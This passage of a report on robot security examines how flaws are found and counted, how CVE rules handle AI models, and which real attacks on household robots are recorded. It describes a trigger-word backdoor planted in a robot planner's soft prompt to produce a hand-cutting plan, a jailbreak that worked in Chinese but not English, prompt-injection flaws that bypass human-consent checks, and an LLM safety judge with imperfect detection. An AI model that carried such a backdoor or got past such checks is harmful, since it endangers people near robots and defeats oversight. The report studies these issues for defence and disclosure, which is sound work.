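Unitree became much more responsive over this period. It had stopped replying to the UniPwn researchers in July 2025, but it answered Laflamme's first message that October within a day. By 18 November its staff had reproduced both Go2 attacks, and the next day it opened a security centre to receive reports. Laflamme thought the security team was badly overstretched but prompt and professional. A researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted a link to the unpublished report on X, which Laflamme considers an honest mistake by someone who should never have received the link.

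Unitree released a patch for CVE-2026-27510 on 24 February 2026. It told Laflamme it would probably leave CVE-2026-27509 unpatched in the Go2's education version because of those users' needs. For the G1, it fixed its cloud service about two months after receiving the report and paid Laflamme $5,000 on 6 August ($4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the other). The $6,700 given earlier may include a later payment.

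Unitree may also have had financial reasons to change. Recorded Future says the company filed in March 2026 for a stock market listing reported to be worth $610 million, and investors would probably notice another dispute like the one over UniPwn. A company that answers and pays researchers will probably receive more reports, so Unitree's growing number of CVE records is poor evidence that its robots are becoming less secure.

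### Thirty-eight flaws in seven hours

The strongest evidence that searching has become faster is the consumer robot study that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published in March 2026. They used CAI, an open-source AI agent that Alias Robotics developed for security testing. For each robot, they gave CAI only the product name and access to the machine. It looked for ways in, tested them and, where feasible, built working exploits. People guided it throughout and stepped in when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud service.

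The team reports 38 flaws in the lawnmower, exoskeleton and window cleaner after about seven hours of testing. It rated 16 as critical, 14 as high, six as medium and two as low. The 38 flaws equal about 15% of the 255 robot records in the RHC database.

The total of 38 depends on a generous definition of a vulnerability. Two of the 14 high-severity entries have no CVSS score because they concern privacy law. The window cleaner's cloud service collected too much data and gave users no way to exercise their legal rights over it. Three flaws mentioned earlier have weaker evidence, and the researchers inferred a fourth, an unlocked hardware port, from the chip maker's usual settings without checking the robot. Two lawnmower entries both describe unencrypted messages. Leaving out the privacy and unverified entries and merging the two lawnmower entries would reduce the total to 31. One of the remaining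 entries concerns outdated software with a flaw that already had a CVE number. According to the paper, most but not all of the 38 would qualify for their own CVE numbers.

Even 31 flaws in seven hours is fast, but it is less certain how much of the speed came from AI. The researchers estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours for the same three robots, nearly five times as long. But they describe their own times as approximate rather than controlled measurements, and no group of experts tested all three robots under the same conditions. An outside human team did test the exoskeleton and got what the paper calls similar results in about five hours. That is useful evidence, but without a list of the team's findings, it is impossible to tell whether people and AI found the same flaws.

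Most of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Alias Robotics develops CAI, and a European project to develop the company's Robot Immune System partly funded the study. The researchers argue that such products need to incorporate AI to keep up with AI-assisted attackers. Lucas Apa, a co-author, works for IOActive, which advertises its robot security assessments at the end of its own article about the study. These interests are a reason to be careful with the researchers' own severity ratings, as with the RVD, and also with the study's time comparison.

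The researchers tried to contact all three manufacturers. The only reply they quote is Hypershell's refusal to accept reports. They chose not to request CVE numbers because they think the CVE system mainly gives researchers credentials and does little to get products fixed. They also argue that AI will produce far more reports than the system can handle.

This decision leaves a large gap in the yearly figures, because a chart of new CVE numbers would include none of the flaws the study found. In the model, the study sharply increased the share of flaws found and disclosed in these three products, but the share given an identifier was zero.

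IOActive argues that little has changed since 2017, because newer robots have the same kinds of flaws it found then, including missing logins, unencrypted messages and unsigned updates. The 2017 project found fewer than four flaws per robot, while the 2026 study found almost 13. This increase doesn't show that robots have become three times less secure, because the two projects tested different robots from different makers, with different tools, and probably had different rules for splitting a problem into several flaws. The comparison does show that the same kinds of flaws still appear in new products.

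### Telling worse security from more searching

The most direct test would be to examine a fixed sample of robots repeatedly. A laboratory could test ten widely sold models for the same number of hours each, then do the same with their successors two years later. It would also need to keep the original robots and firmware and retest them, because its tools will have improved. Suppose testers find four flaws in an old robot, and two years later better tools find 12 in its successor. If the new tools also find 12 in the old robot with its original firmware, the apparent tripling comes entirely from better searching. If they find only six in the old robot, the successor probably has more flaws.

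*Flaws per hour of testing* is easier to measure. If researchers spend twice as long and find twice as many flaws, the rate is unchanged and there is no sign that robots have got worse. But researchers seldom record their hours carefully, and the rate depends on which kinds of flaw they count. Laflamme and Peng found two serious flaws within a week of receiving the Go2, whereas the two G1 records took Laflamme about three months. Unitree's security may have improved, or the G1 may have been a harder target. Comparing either result with the 38-flaw study would be misleading, because that study's list includes minor findings such as an app whose code was easy to read.

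Testing a tool on known flaws can show how many it misses. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 (52%) known past bugs in one codebase without hints. If a tool with that success rate found 12 flaws in a robot, a rough estimate of the total would be 12 ÷ 0.52, or about 23. The estimate would be too low if the robot's remaining flaws were harder to find than the known ones, which seems likely.

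*Capture-recapture* estimates the total from the overlap between two independent searches. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch already has marks. With flaws, two teams test the same robot without sharing their results. If team A has found half of all the flaws, it should also have found about half of those on team B's list. This gives:

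estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) ÷ flaws found by both

In this invented example, two teams test a robot one year and its successor the next:

| | First robot | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Found by team A | 6 | 12 |
| Found by team B | 5 | 10 |
| Found by both | 2 | 8 |
| Different flaws found | 9 | 14 |
| Estimated total | 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 | 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15 |

The number of known flaws rises from nine to 14, but the estimated total stays at 15. The teams have become better at finding flaws, and the successor appears to have no more of them than its predecessor.

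The estimates are rough because the counts are so small. A common correction for small samples adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 13 flaws for the first robot and about 15 for the successor. The usual approximate 95% ranges are 9 to 20 for the first robot and 14 to 17 for the successor, so the successor could have several more flaws than the first robot or several fewer.

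The method assumes that both teams test the same firmware, that nobody fixes anything between the two tests, and that the teams can tell when they have found the same flaw. It also assumes that they work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The last assumption is almost certainly false for robots. An open control panel is much easier to notice than a subtle memory error, so both teams will tend to find the same obvious flaws, and this extra overlap makes the estimate too low. If the successor had another 15 flaws that neither team's methods could detect, the estimate would still be 15.

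The exoskeleton study almost provides a real example. The AI-assisted team found 12 flaws and an outside team tested the same product, but the paper does not report how many flaws the outside team found or how many both teams found. If the outside team also found 12 and 11 were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 13, leaving almost none undiscovered. If only six were on both lists, the estimate would be 24, with six still undiscovered.

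CVE records can't show how often separate teams find the same flaw, because the list is designed to give each flaw one number and repeat discoveries usually go unrecorded. Manufacturers with bounty programmes have better data because they receive the duplicate reports. DJI, for example, says that two independent researchers reported the Romo flaw. If manufacturers published the number of independent reports for each flaw they fixed, outsiders could start estimating how many flaws remained undiscovered.

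## Do the databases capture attacks on the AI that controls a robot?

Vulnerability databases record flaws in the software around a robot's AI model fairly well, but they are poorly suited to recording attacks on the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reported only one known NVD entry, as of September 2022, for a vulnerability in a machine-learning model, which was part of an email spam filter.

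### An ordinary flaw in AI software

LeRobot is a free library from the AI company Hugging Face for training and running the models that control robots. It has nearly 24,000 stars on GitHub, according to The Hacker News (2026). A robot can use LeRobot to send sensor data to a second computer, which runs the model and sends back actions. The two computers exchange some of this data in pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data, and neither checks who sent it. Someone who can reach either computer over the network can therefore run their own program on it.

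This flaw, CVE-2026-25874, is unrelated to how the model behaves, and it fits easily into a CVE record. CVE Program's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) lists a weakness type (CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data), the affected versions (up to 0.5.1) and a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3. According to Doolpa (2026), the developers plan to stop using pickle for this purpose in version 0.6.0, so owners should be able to check for the fix by version number.

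A CVE number also lets other services add information about the flaw. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-25874* lists an EPSS score of 0.2%, which is the estimated chance that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days. OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026) is an entry in an AI incident monitor, although it describes no attack.

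The record contains little information about physical danger. An attacker who controls the computer connected to a robot arm could presumably move the arm, but VulnCheck, which assigned the record's number, left the safety metric undefined and rated harm to other systems as "none".

### A planner with hidden trigger words

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University attacked a model's behaviour instead. Their paper, *MuTRAP*, accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference, studies household robots that ask a large language model (LLM) for a list of steps to carry out. Many robots can share one LLM on a central server. Each robot also has a *soft prompt*, a small set of trained values that adapts the LLM to that robot's job.

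The attacker corrupts the training of the soft prompt without changing the LLM. The robot then plans normally until a request contains a secret trigger word, which makes the LLM produce a harmful plan, such as cutting a person's hand.

The team tested seven openly available models with two trigger words each. Attack success ranged from 97.3% to 100%, and harmful steps almost never appeared without a trigger, so ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. In a household simulator, five of the planners averaged success rates of 37.4% to 68.8% on everyday tasks without the attack and 44.5% to 70.7% with it.

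The attack success figures include partial credit for incomplete plans. The main harmful plan has three steps (find a knife, pick it up, cut the hand), and each is worth a third of a point. A plan that stops after picking up the knife scores 67%, even though a robot making a salad might do the same. The attack was still very reliable at its lowest score, 97.3%, because the full harmful plan must have appeared at least 91.9% of the time, which is the rate if every failure lacked just one step.

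There is much less evidence about physical harm. The researchers showed a real robot arm carrying out a harmful plan with a toy knife and a toy hand, but they don't report how many physical trials they ran. They tested only household tasks and no proprietary models. The attacker also needs to supply the training data or have access to the training process, which is usually much harder than connecting to a robot that has no password.

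The two cases would look very different in a database:

| | LeRobot flaw | Trigger-word attack |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A named public library | Soft prompts made for an experiment |
| Cause | Code that trusts data from strangers | Values learned in corrupted training |
| Affected versions | Up to 0.5.1 | No public version |
| Remedy | Change the code | Retrain on clean data, or try to catch harmful plans |
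| Result of a test | Works or doesn't | Works in a certain share of attempts |

The Binghamton attack would be unlikely to get a CVE record, because version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules, which took effect in August 2024, advises against assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. A corrupted soft prompt published for robot owners to download might qualify, because the rules allow numbers for products that someone has modified to be malicious. The record could identify the file so that owners could delete it.

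### No faulty line and no clear fix

Other attacks on models are harder to record, even though CWE has an entry, CWE-1427, for software that builds prompts in a way that lets outsiders insert their own instructions. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* explains that an LLM often cannot tell malicious language from legitimate instructions. This weakness comes from how LLMs work, so there is no faulty line of code to correct, and a record for one robot might apply to every robot that uses a similar model.

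The number of flaws to count is also unclear. Under the CVE rules, flaws that can be fixed independently get separate numbers, but they share one number if it is uncertain whether they can. If a thousand differently worded requests get past a robot's restrictions, retraining might block 900 of them and leave the rest. Nobody could say in advance whether the requests exposed one flaw or many. The rules also require a single CVE number for products that share vulnerable *code*, but a trained model consists mainly of numerical values, which may not count as code.

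Even the remedies work only some of the time. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) used a second LLM to judge a robot's plan before the robot acts. They inserted harmful steps into ordinary household plans and asked six models to find them. When the models read the whole plan at once, they caught between 50.7% and 95.5% of the harmful plans, depending on the model.

A more elaborate version checked each step separately. It helped the weaker models but made some of the others flag harmless actions, such as walking towards a bin. For xAI's Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 92.9% to 68.9%. In a real home, where hardly any plans are malicious, false alarms would make up a much larger share of the flagged plans. A robot maker that installed such a judge could reasonably say it had reduced the problem, but a database field that allows only "fixed"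 or "not fixed" could not record this accurately.

### How much of the danger is in the model?

Gaps in the records of model flaws may not matter much yet if attackers can simply log in to a robot. *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, the December 2025 analysis that found ten flaws in Unitree's Go2 robot dog, takes roughly this view and argues that security research focuses too much on the model.

Five of the ten flaws are in the robot's wireless set-up and network connections, and one is in a hardware port that lets someone replace the firmware. The other four are in what the paper calls core components. One involves the phone app, two involve the cloud service that records who owns each robot, and only one is in the AI model. In that one, the robot refused inappropriate requests in English but complied with equivalent ones in Chinese.

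This model flaw has the weakest evidence of physical danger. The paper describes insults and unsafe role-play and suggests that similar requests might affect movement, but it doesn't demonstrate this or report the number of attempts. By contrast, someone on the same network could log in with a default password and alter the robot's control software.

One in ten is a poor estimate of the share of robot flaws that lie in models, because the researchers studied the app, radio traffic, cloud service and hardware in several ways but tested the AI mainly by giving it prompts in different languages. The total of ten is also debatable. Three of the wireless flaws depend on the same built-in encryption key, and the paper calls all ten "previously undocumented" although UniPwn had covered the same Bluetooth system three months earlier.

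In their survey, Li and colleagues argue for studying models. They list 13 kinds of attack and argue that an error in perception can lead to bad reasoning, unsafe plans and dangerous actions. Many robots also share the same ready-made image-recognition components, so a weakness in one component can affect every robot that uses it. This matters especially for *vision-language-action models*, which turn images and instructions directly into movement and may not produce a written plan for a judge to read.

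Much of the evidence in the survey doesn't show what a passer-by could do to a robot on the street. The survey lists 29 attacks that use altered images or objects to fool visual perception. Of these, 20 assume that the attacker has full access to the model, and 15 alter the image digitally instead of changing something in the physical world. Such attacks can still reveal real weaknesses.

For today's consumer robots, *Beyond Model Jailbreak* has the stronger argument, because a missing login gives an attacker reliable control with little effort. Model attacks will probably become relatively more important as makers fix these basic mistakes and let robots act on more of what they see and hear. Some problems are neither model attacks nor basic security mistakes. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Not an Accident* that the collision-avoidance software on humanoid robots can fail during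 ordinary-looking tasks when its settings don't suit the situation.

### What the rules allow

The CVE rules don't exempt AI products. Workshop notes from the CVE Program (2024) summarise the policy as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" But specialists disagree about which cases qualify. When the programme's AI working group surveyed its members, the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to notes from the CVE Program (2025). Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) from that October describe a draft guide to when AI flaws should get CVE numbers. The group that wrote it thought most problems arose in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves.

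NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for this position by comparing a model to a database that runs a malicious query. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed the query on. NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks security, and whether a CVE number would help users of that model fix the problem. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, except possibly for deliberately poisoned models.

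Some prompt attacks do fit this approach. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces a record of a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that could let hostile text reveal private information. The record lists the exact versions affected. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* has a record of a flaw in an Amazon toolkit for AI agents, fixed in version 0.8.5, that could let a prompt bypass the requirement for human consent before running code. A similar record could describe a robot that should ask its owner before picking up a knife, but that a prompt can cause to skip this step.

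NVIDIA's argument is weaker if the application's only safeguard is another AI model. Under the CVE rules, getting past a detector usually isn't a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claims to detect that specific pattern. A request that fooled both a robot's planner and its safety judge might therefore not count as a vulnerability in either. NVIDIA also publishes AI models, so it has an interest in not having CVE numbers assigned to them.

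The security company Palo Alto Networks says in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* that AI systems need a catalogue of security risks because the CVE Program has traditionally covered vulnerabilities but not malicious components.

VicOne perhaps has the scope best suited to robots of any CNA, because it explicitly includes "perception, decision-making, and actuation logic". This lets VicOne consider a report about a robot's AI, but it doesn't change what the CVE Program counts as a vulnerability. VicOne tries to reproduce each problem before assigning a CVE number. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 16.8% chance (0.7⁵) of failing five times in a row, so a real flaw could look like a false report.

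Specialised catalogues avoid some of these difficulties. According to the security company Zafran, MITRE ATLAS maps the methods attackers use against AI systems, and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) classifies AI failures by stage of development. ATLAS could describe trigger-word attacks in general without naming a vulnerable robot. That makes it useful for planning defences, but the number of methods it lists does not measure how many robots are vulnerable.

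People who find a flaw may also have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

### What a useful record would contain

A record of a model flaw should resemble the report of an experiment more than an ordinary CVE record. The delivery robot in this example is invented:

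| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Robot and software | Delivery robot, control software 4.2 |
| Model | Exact name, version, settings and a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Other products using the model | Two, both untested |
| Access needed | Attacker can place a sign where the robot will see it |
| Definition of success | Robot leaves the pavement and enters the road |
| Success in simulation | 120 of 200 trials (60%) |
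| Same behaviour without the attack | 1 of 200 trials |
| Success with the real robot | 9 of 20 trials (45%) |
| Physical effect | 30 kg robot enters the road at walking speed |
| Success after the remedy (software 4.3) | 10 of 200 simulated trials (5%) |

More trials give a more precise estimate of the success rate. If an attack succeeds in 120 of 200 trials, the rate is 60% and the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 67%. If it succeeds in 12 of 20, the rate is still 60%, but the interval is about 39% to 78%. The trials without the attack matter because a badly designed robot might drive into the road anyway.

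A precise definition of success would prevent the ambiguity in the Binghamton scores, where finding a knife counts as much as cutting someone. Simulated and physical trials need separate figures, since a physical robot may fail to carry out a plan that looks dangerous.

The record would give the attack's success rate after the remedy instead of just marking it "fixed". Even at a rate of 5%, an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts unnoticed would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The record should therefore also show whether the robot limits or reports repeated attempts.

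If the model runs on a cloud service, its owner may change it while the robot's software version stays the same, so each result also needs a test date. Someone would have to repeat the trials after each major model update, so these records take more work to maintain than ordinary ones.

AVID or the RHC database could hold such records and link them to CVE numbers where a particular product has a flaw its maker can fix. The public records could omit the sign's wording, which the finder could send privately to the robot's maker.

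## What attacks on robots in use have been recorded?

In the best-documented attacks on robots in people's homes, strangers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in the United States over a few days in May 2024. The timeline in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 842* begins on 24 May, when someone steered a vacuum around the home of Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer, and shouted racial slurs through its speaker. The same day, a hacked X2 reportedly chased a dog in Los Angeles. On 29 May, a voice from a third vacuum shouted obscenities at its owner in El Paso, Texas, until the owner unplugged it.

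Swenson first heard something like a broken-up radio signal, according to Global News. He then opened the Ecovacs app and saw that a stranger was using the vacuum's camera and controls, which makes a simple malfunction unlikely. The total number of victims is unclear, but Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports at least three.

Ecovacs blamed *credential stuffing*, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites, and denied that anyone had breached its systems. But researchers had publicly described weaknesses in the X2's PIN and Bluetooth systems in December 2023. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*, the phone app checked the PIN, but the server and the vacuum did not. An attacker might also have combined the two methods by logging in with a stolen password and then bypassing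 the PIN. If stolen passwords were the only cause, these were security incidents without a vulnerability, and no CVE record would reflect them.

### Grading the evidence

Confirmation by the maker or an authority such as the police is the strongest evidence of an attack. Victims' accounts are usually good evidence that something happened but poor evidence of how it happened. Attackers' claims deserve less trust, because hackers may exaggerate to get attention or money. Researchers who gain access to strangers' robots often document it thoroughly, but their success doesn't show that a criminal did the same, so these cases need a separate grade.

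The DJI Romo case described earlier belongs in that separate grade. DJI confirmed the flaw and said it had paid a researcher a reward, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. Sammy Azdoufal reportedly received $30,000, though DJI did not make clear which discovery the reward was for. The number of robots is less certain. Popular Science gives nearly 7,000 but also reproduces a social media post that says over 10,000.

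Azdoufal later gained access to a much larger group of robots. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes The Verge's investigation of Eiliko, a talking companion robot. Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots, and the data included more than 31,000 children's profiles. A reporter tested this by buying an Eiliko and talking to it for ten minutes, and Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. He then altered the robot's memory and its language model's responses, and it told the reporter that her parents had died in a car accident.

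The Eiliko evidence is strong because a journalist independently checked the access. The privacy breach involved strangers' data, but the only robot Azdoufal is known to have altered belonged to a reporter who had agreed to the test. Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to every Eiliko at once.

In an unresolved case in Cologne, Germany, police were investigating in October 2026 the alleged harassment of a 16-year-old girl involving a robot, and were trying to find out who had been giving it commands (Antipov, 2026, *Робот домогался 16-летней девушки. В Германии полиция расследует необычный инцидент*). The Daily Tribune's *Rogue bot* (2026) reports that police seized the robot. If its authorised operator sent the commands, this was misuse by an insider and possibly a crime, but not a break-in. It was a security incident if a stranger sent them.

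| Case | Date | Machines | Physical effect | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs X2 vacuums, US | 24–29 May 2024 | At least 3 | Strangers moved robots and shouted abuse through them | Victims' reports, partly confirmed by the maker | AI Incident Database |
| DJI Romo vacuums, 24 countries | Early 2026 | Nearly 7,000 within reach | None reported | Researcher access; maker confirmed the flaw | Popular Science |
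| Hookii lawnmowers | Published March 2026 | 267 within reach | None reported | Researcher access | Alias Robotics study |
| Eiliko companion robots | Published October 2026 | About 68,000 within reach, 1 altered | Altered speech in a consented test | Researcher access, checked by a reporter | TechSpot |
| Robot in Cologne | October 2026 | 1 | Alleged harassment | Police investigating; no attacker established | Antipov |

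The machine counts combine the Ecovacs vacuums, which strangers actually took over, with much larger numbers of robots that a researcher could have reached. Adding up the column would give about 75,000 "hacked robots", but malicious strangers are known to have controlled only three of them.

### Robots outside the home

Four of the five cases involve household products, whose owners can talk to journalists. The table is probably missing cases, because a factory that lost control of a robot arm might tell only its insurer.

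Published examples for other types of robot are often flaws or accidents. Failure First, a research programme on how embodied AI systems fail, cites JekyllBot:5, a group of flaws in Aethon's TUG hospital robots. The flaws could let an attacker without a login take over a 600-pound (270 kg) robot in a hospital corridor, but Failure First does not describe anyone doing this to a hospital. Its factory examples are accidents, and its delivery robot examples include collisions and vandalism. Kicking over a delivery robot disrupts a system in use, but counting it as a security incident would mix street vandalism with computer intrusion.

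*SoK*, by May, Krüger and Leich, mentions hackers who remotely controlled a Tesla Model S. It does not say whether the hackers were researchers or whether the car's owner had agreed, so its description is not enough to grade the case. The four autonomous aircraft incidents in its sample all concern safety rather than security.

Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, considers a major cyber-physical incident involving embodied AI "almost certain" within the next decade. Yet the real attack it cites as an early sign is the Ecovacs case. Because the company has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, it would probably have cited a more serious attack on a robot if it had known of one it could discuss publicly.

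### How AI incident databases find and label cases

Several public databases collect harmful events involving AI, and robots are a small part of each.

The **AI Incident Database** organizes reports, mostly from the press, into numbered incidents. Its editors group articles about the same event and add similar events as "variants" instead of giving each a new number. Incident 842 therefore covers all the Ecovacs attacks, with 16 articles attached. This avoids counting one event 16 times, but it also counts the Ecovacs attacks as a single incident, although they had at least three victims in three states.

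The **OECD monitor** also groups news articles, and its AI-generated labels separate incidents from hazards, a distinction taken from OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An incident has led to harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights, while a hazard could plausibly lead to harm.

**AIAAIC** (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers public concerns as well as events. With 1,294 entries, it was the largest of the four databases that May and colleagues downloaded in January 2024. The other three mostly repeated cases already in AIAAIC.

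MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reclassifies entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm, and refers readers to that database for the source data, so it is not an independent source of cases. Its labels can help people search, but they don't always separate attacks from vulnerabilities. A machine correctly classified the Ecovacs case under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", but filtering by that label would also return flaws that nobody has exploited.

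### How many entries involve a robot and an attacker?

May and colleagues provide the best basis for an estimate. They combined AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and two smaller collections, for a total of 2,397 entries. They excluded entries that were too old, no longer had available sources or were unrelated to safety or security, which left 648. Almost a third of these were duplicates, and removing them left 442. After a closer reading, they kept 240 incidents from 2014 to 2023.

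| Type of machine | Incidents | Safety only | Security only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 24 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 79 | 76 | 0 | 3 |
| Autonomous aircraft | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All other AI systems | 133 | 31 | 62 | 40 |

Robots account for 24 of the 240 incidents (10%), and only three of those 24 have any connection to security. The number of attacks may be even lower. One security case that May and colleagues mention is a hotel robot with serious vulnerabilities. Although they meant to leave out problems that might merely lead to an incident, nothing in their description suggests that anyone attacked the robot.

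A rough estimate from these figures is that the AI Incident Database has about 25 robot incidents, of which about three involve security. Its incident numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026, according to its front page (AI Incident Database). The estimate assumes that those incidents have the same mix as the 2,397 entries, and that the entries contained duplicates at the same rate as the 648. There would then be about 1,635 distinct cases among the entries, of which 1.5% involved robots (24 ÷ 1,635) and 0.2% involved robots and had a security element.

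The real shares could be quite different, because one researcher selected and classified the incidents and the sample ends in 2023. Chatbots and fake images have since become much more common, which has probably reduced the robots' share. None of the five newest incidents on the database's front page in September 2026 involved a robot.

### Five entries and one attack

The OECD monitor has at least five entries about robot vacuums, and they show how misleading a simple count can be.

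The oldest record, OECD's *Robot Vacuum Data Leak Exposes User Privacy Risks* (2023), concerns intimate photographs that appeared online. Someone had improperly shared data collected for product development, and no outsider broke into a vacuum. Mayoral-Vilches's table of cybersecurity incidents includes Roomba photographs that may be from the same case.

OECD's *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks* (2024) covers a demonstration in which a researcher took over an Ecovacs vacuum with the owner's consent. The AI-generated explanation mentions the consent but still describes the access as actual harm to the family's privacy. The entry combines seven articles, six labelled as incidents and one as a hazard. Two have almost the same headline and are probably copies of one story. Another is mainly about a separate problem, Ecovacs collecting photos and audio to train AI.

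Of the five, only OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025) records a malicious hijacking. It describes one victim and is dated 20 January 2025, almost eight months after the attacks, so a yearly chart based on entry dates would put the hijacking in the wrong year.

The other two entries are about the DJI Romo. The monitor published one in February 2026 and the other, OECD's *Robot Vacuum AI Security Flaw Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), in March. The March entry's explanation treats exploitation of the flaw as fact, but Popular Science reports that Azdoufal chose not to exploit it. Headlines may have contributed to the confusion. Popular Science's headline describes a man gaining "control of 7,000 robot vacuums", and TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* refers to a "global army".

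The five entries therefore describe four events, and in only one of these did a malicious outsider take over a robot.

Press coverage also determines which attacks become known. The Ecovacs attacks took place in May 2024, but the 16 articles in Incident 842 followed an investigation by the Australian broadcaster ABC that October. Without that investigation, the best-documented attack on household robots might have no entry. At least six of the 15 articles besides ABC's credit the broadcaster, and many of the 16 repeat the same interviews, so they provide weaker corroboration than 16 independent reports would.

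The number of articles about an incident is also a poor guide to its importance. The AI Incident Database has 27 reports about a security robot that ran over a child in a shopping mall in 2016, more than for the whole series of Ecovacs attacks. Both of Azdoufal's discoveries became public through The Verge, so one researcher and one news outlet account for most of the robots in the case table.

Editors also add events long after they happen. One of the police cases on the database's front page in September 2026 cites a news story from October 2022. An increase in new entries may therefore mean editors have been catching up on earlier years.

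### Classifying the Ecovacs attacks

In *Position* (December 2024), Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI security incidents. They asked 12 industry experts what such a report should contain and compared the answers with existing databases. Three of the authors tested a draft on real cases. They mostly agreed with each other, but had trouble classifying harm and judging whether an incident could affect other systems.

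The form has 30 fields in five parts. This table fills it in for the Ecovacs attacks, using "not recorded" where Incident 842 lacks the information.

| Field | Ecovacs attacks |
|---|---|
| **Basic details** | |
| Incident ID | AI Incident Database 842 |
| Reporter | Daniel Atherton, the entry's editor |
| Organisation | AI Incident Database |
| Date | 24–29 May 2024 |
| **AI system** | |
| Model type | Not recorded |
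| Model version | Not recorded |
| Exact model specification | Not recorded |
| Stage of life cycle | In operation |
| Physical setting | Yes, people's homes |
| Intended use | Cleaning floors |
| Actual use | Watching and harassing people, chasing a dog |
| Origin of training data | Not recorded |
| Origin of model weights | Not recorded |
| Origin of code | Not recorded |
| System prompt | Not recorded |
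| **Incident** | |
| Test or real event | Real event |
| Root cause | Disputed: stolen passwords or flaws in the product |
| Malicious intent | Yes |
| Attack type | Unauthorised remote control |
| Target | The robot's controls, apparently not its AI model |
| Hardware | Deebot X2, including its camera and speaker |
| Access | Live video and remote control |
| Security measures | Password, and a PIN that only the app checked |
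| Fail-safe measures | None recorded; one owner unplugged the robot |
| **Consequences** | |
| Regulations broken | Not recorded |
| Harm | Harassment and loss of privacy; no reported injuries |
| Security impact | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Could affect other systems | Yes, at least other X2 vacuums |
| **Other information** | |
| Related incidents | The OECD's January 2025 entry |
| Comments | At least three robots; total unclear |

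The form clearly separates real attacks from tests and malicious attackers from curious owners, which would have prevented much of the confusion in the OECD entries. It has no field for the number of machines, so that has to go under comments. It also cannot yet handle systems with several AI models, and a robot may well use separate models for vision, speech and movement.

Seven of the 11 fields about the AI system are blank. Bieringer and colleagues expect some readers to find their form too long, and say it is an ideal version that others could shorten. A shorter form would lose little for cases taken from press reports, because journalists seldom know a vacuum's model version, but a manufacturer could fill in far more of the fields.

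The Ecovacs attacks count as an AI security incident under the paper's main definition, which covers harmful events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI *system*, including a robot vacuum. But an appendix puts events that affect the system and not the AI *model* in a separate category. The attacks would belong there instead, since the attackers seem to have used the vacuum's ordinary controls. Azdoufal's changes to the Eiliko robot are closer to an attack on AI because he altered its language model's output, but he did so without malicious intent and with the owner's consent.

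The main definition also includes "potential" compromises, so it covers vulnerabilities and the results of security tests. Many of the 255 robot flaws in the RHC database could therefore count as incidents even if nobody had attacked a robot. Bieringer and colleagues accept that a stricter definition may be better in the long run.

They judged that AI security incidents "seem not to occur widely". The only collection they found that focuses on AI security had 32 anonymously reported cases. They argue that a reporting system should start collecting cases before attacks become common.

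The robot cases from 2025 and 2026 described here do not overturn that judgement, because none is a confirmed malicious takeover of a robot. The DJI, Hookii and Eiliko cases and the flaw in Shark vacuums are researchers' findings, and the Cologne case is unresolved.

### The Failure First collection

Failure First made one of the few attempts at an incident list devoted to embodied AI. It compiled 38 incidents from 2000 to 2026 in one day, 19 March 2026. It drew on the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database, three US government sources of accident and injury reports, and its own list of gaps in regulation.

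The collection covers 14 areas, from surgery and mining to warfare, but its announcement gives no rule for what qualifies as an incident or where one incident ends and the next begins. One entry covers a robot's fall down stairs, another 77 construction accidents, and a third more than 274 deaths reported in connection with the da Vinci surgical robot. The number of entries is therefore a very poor measure of how often robots cause harm.

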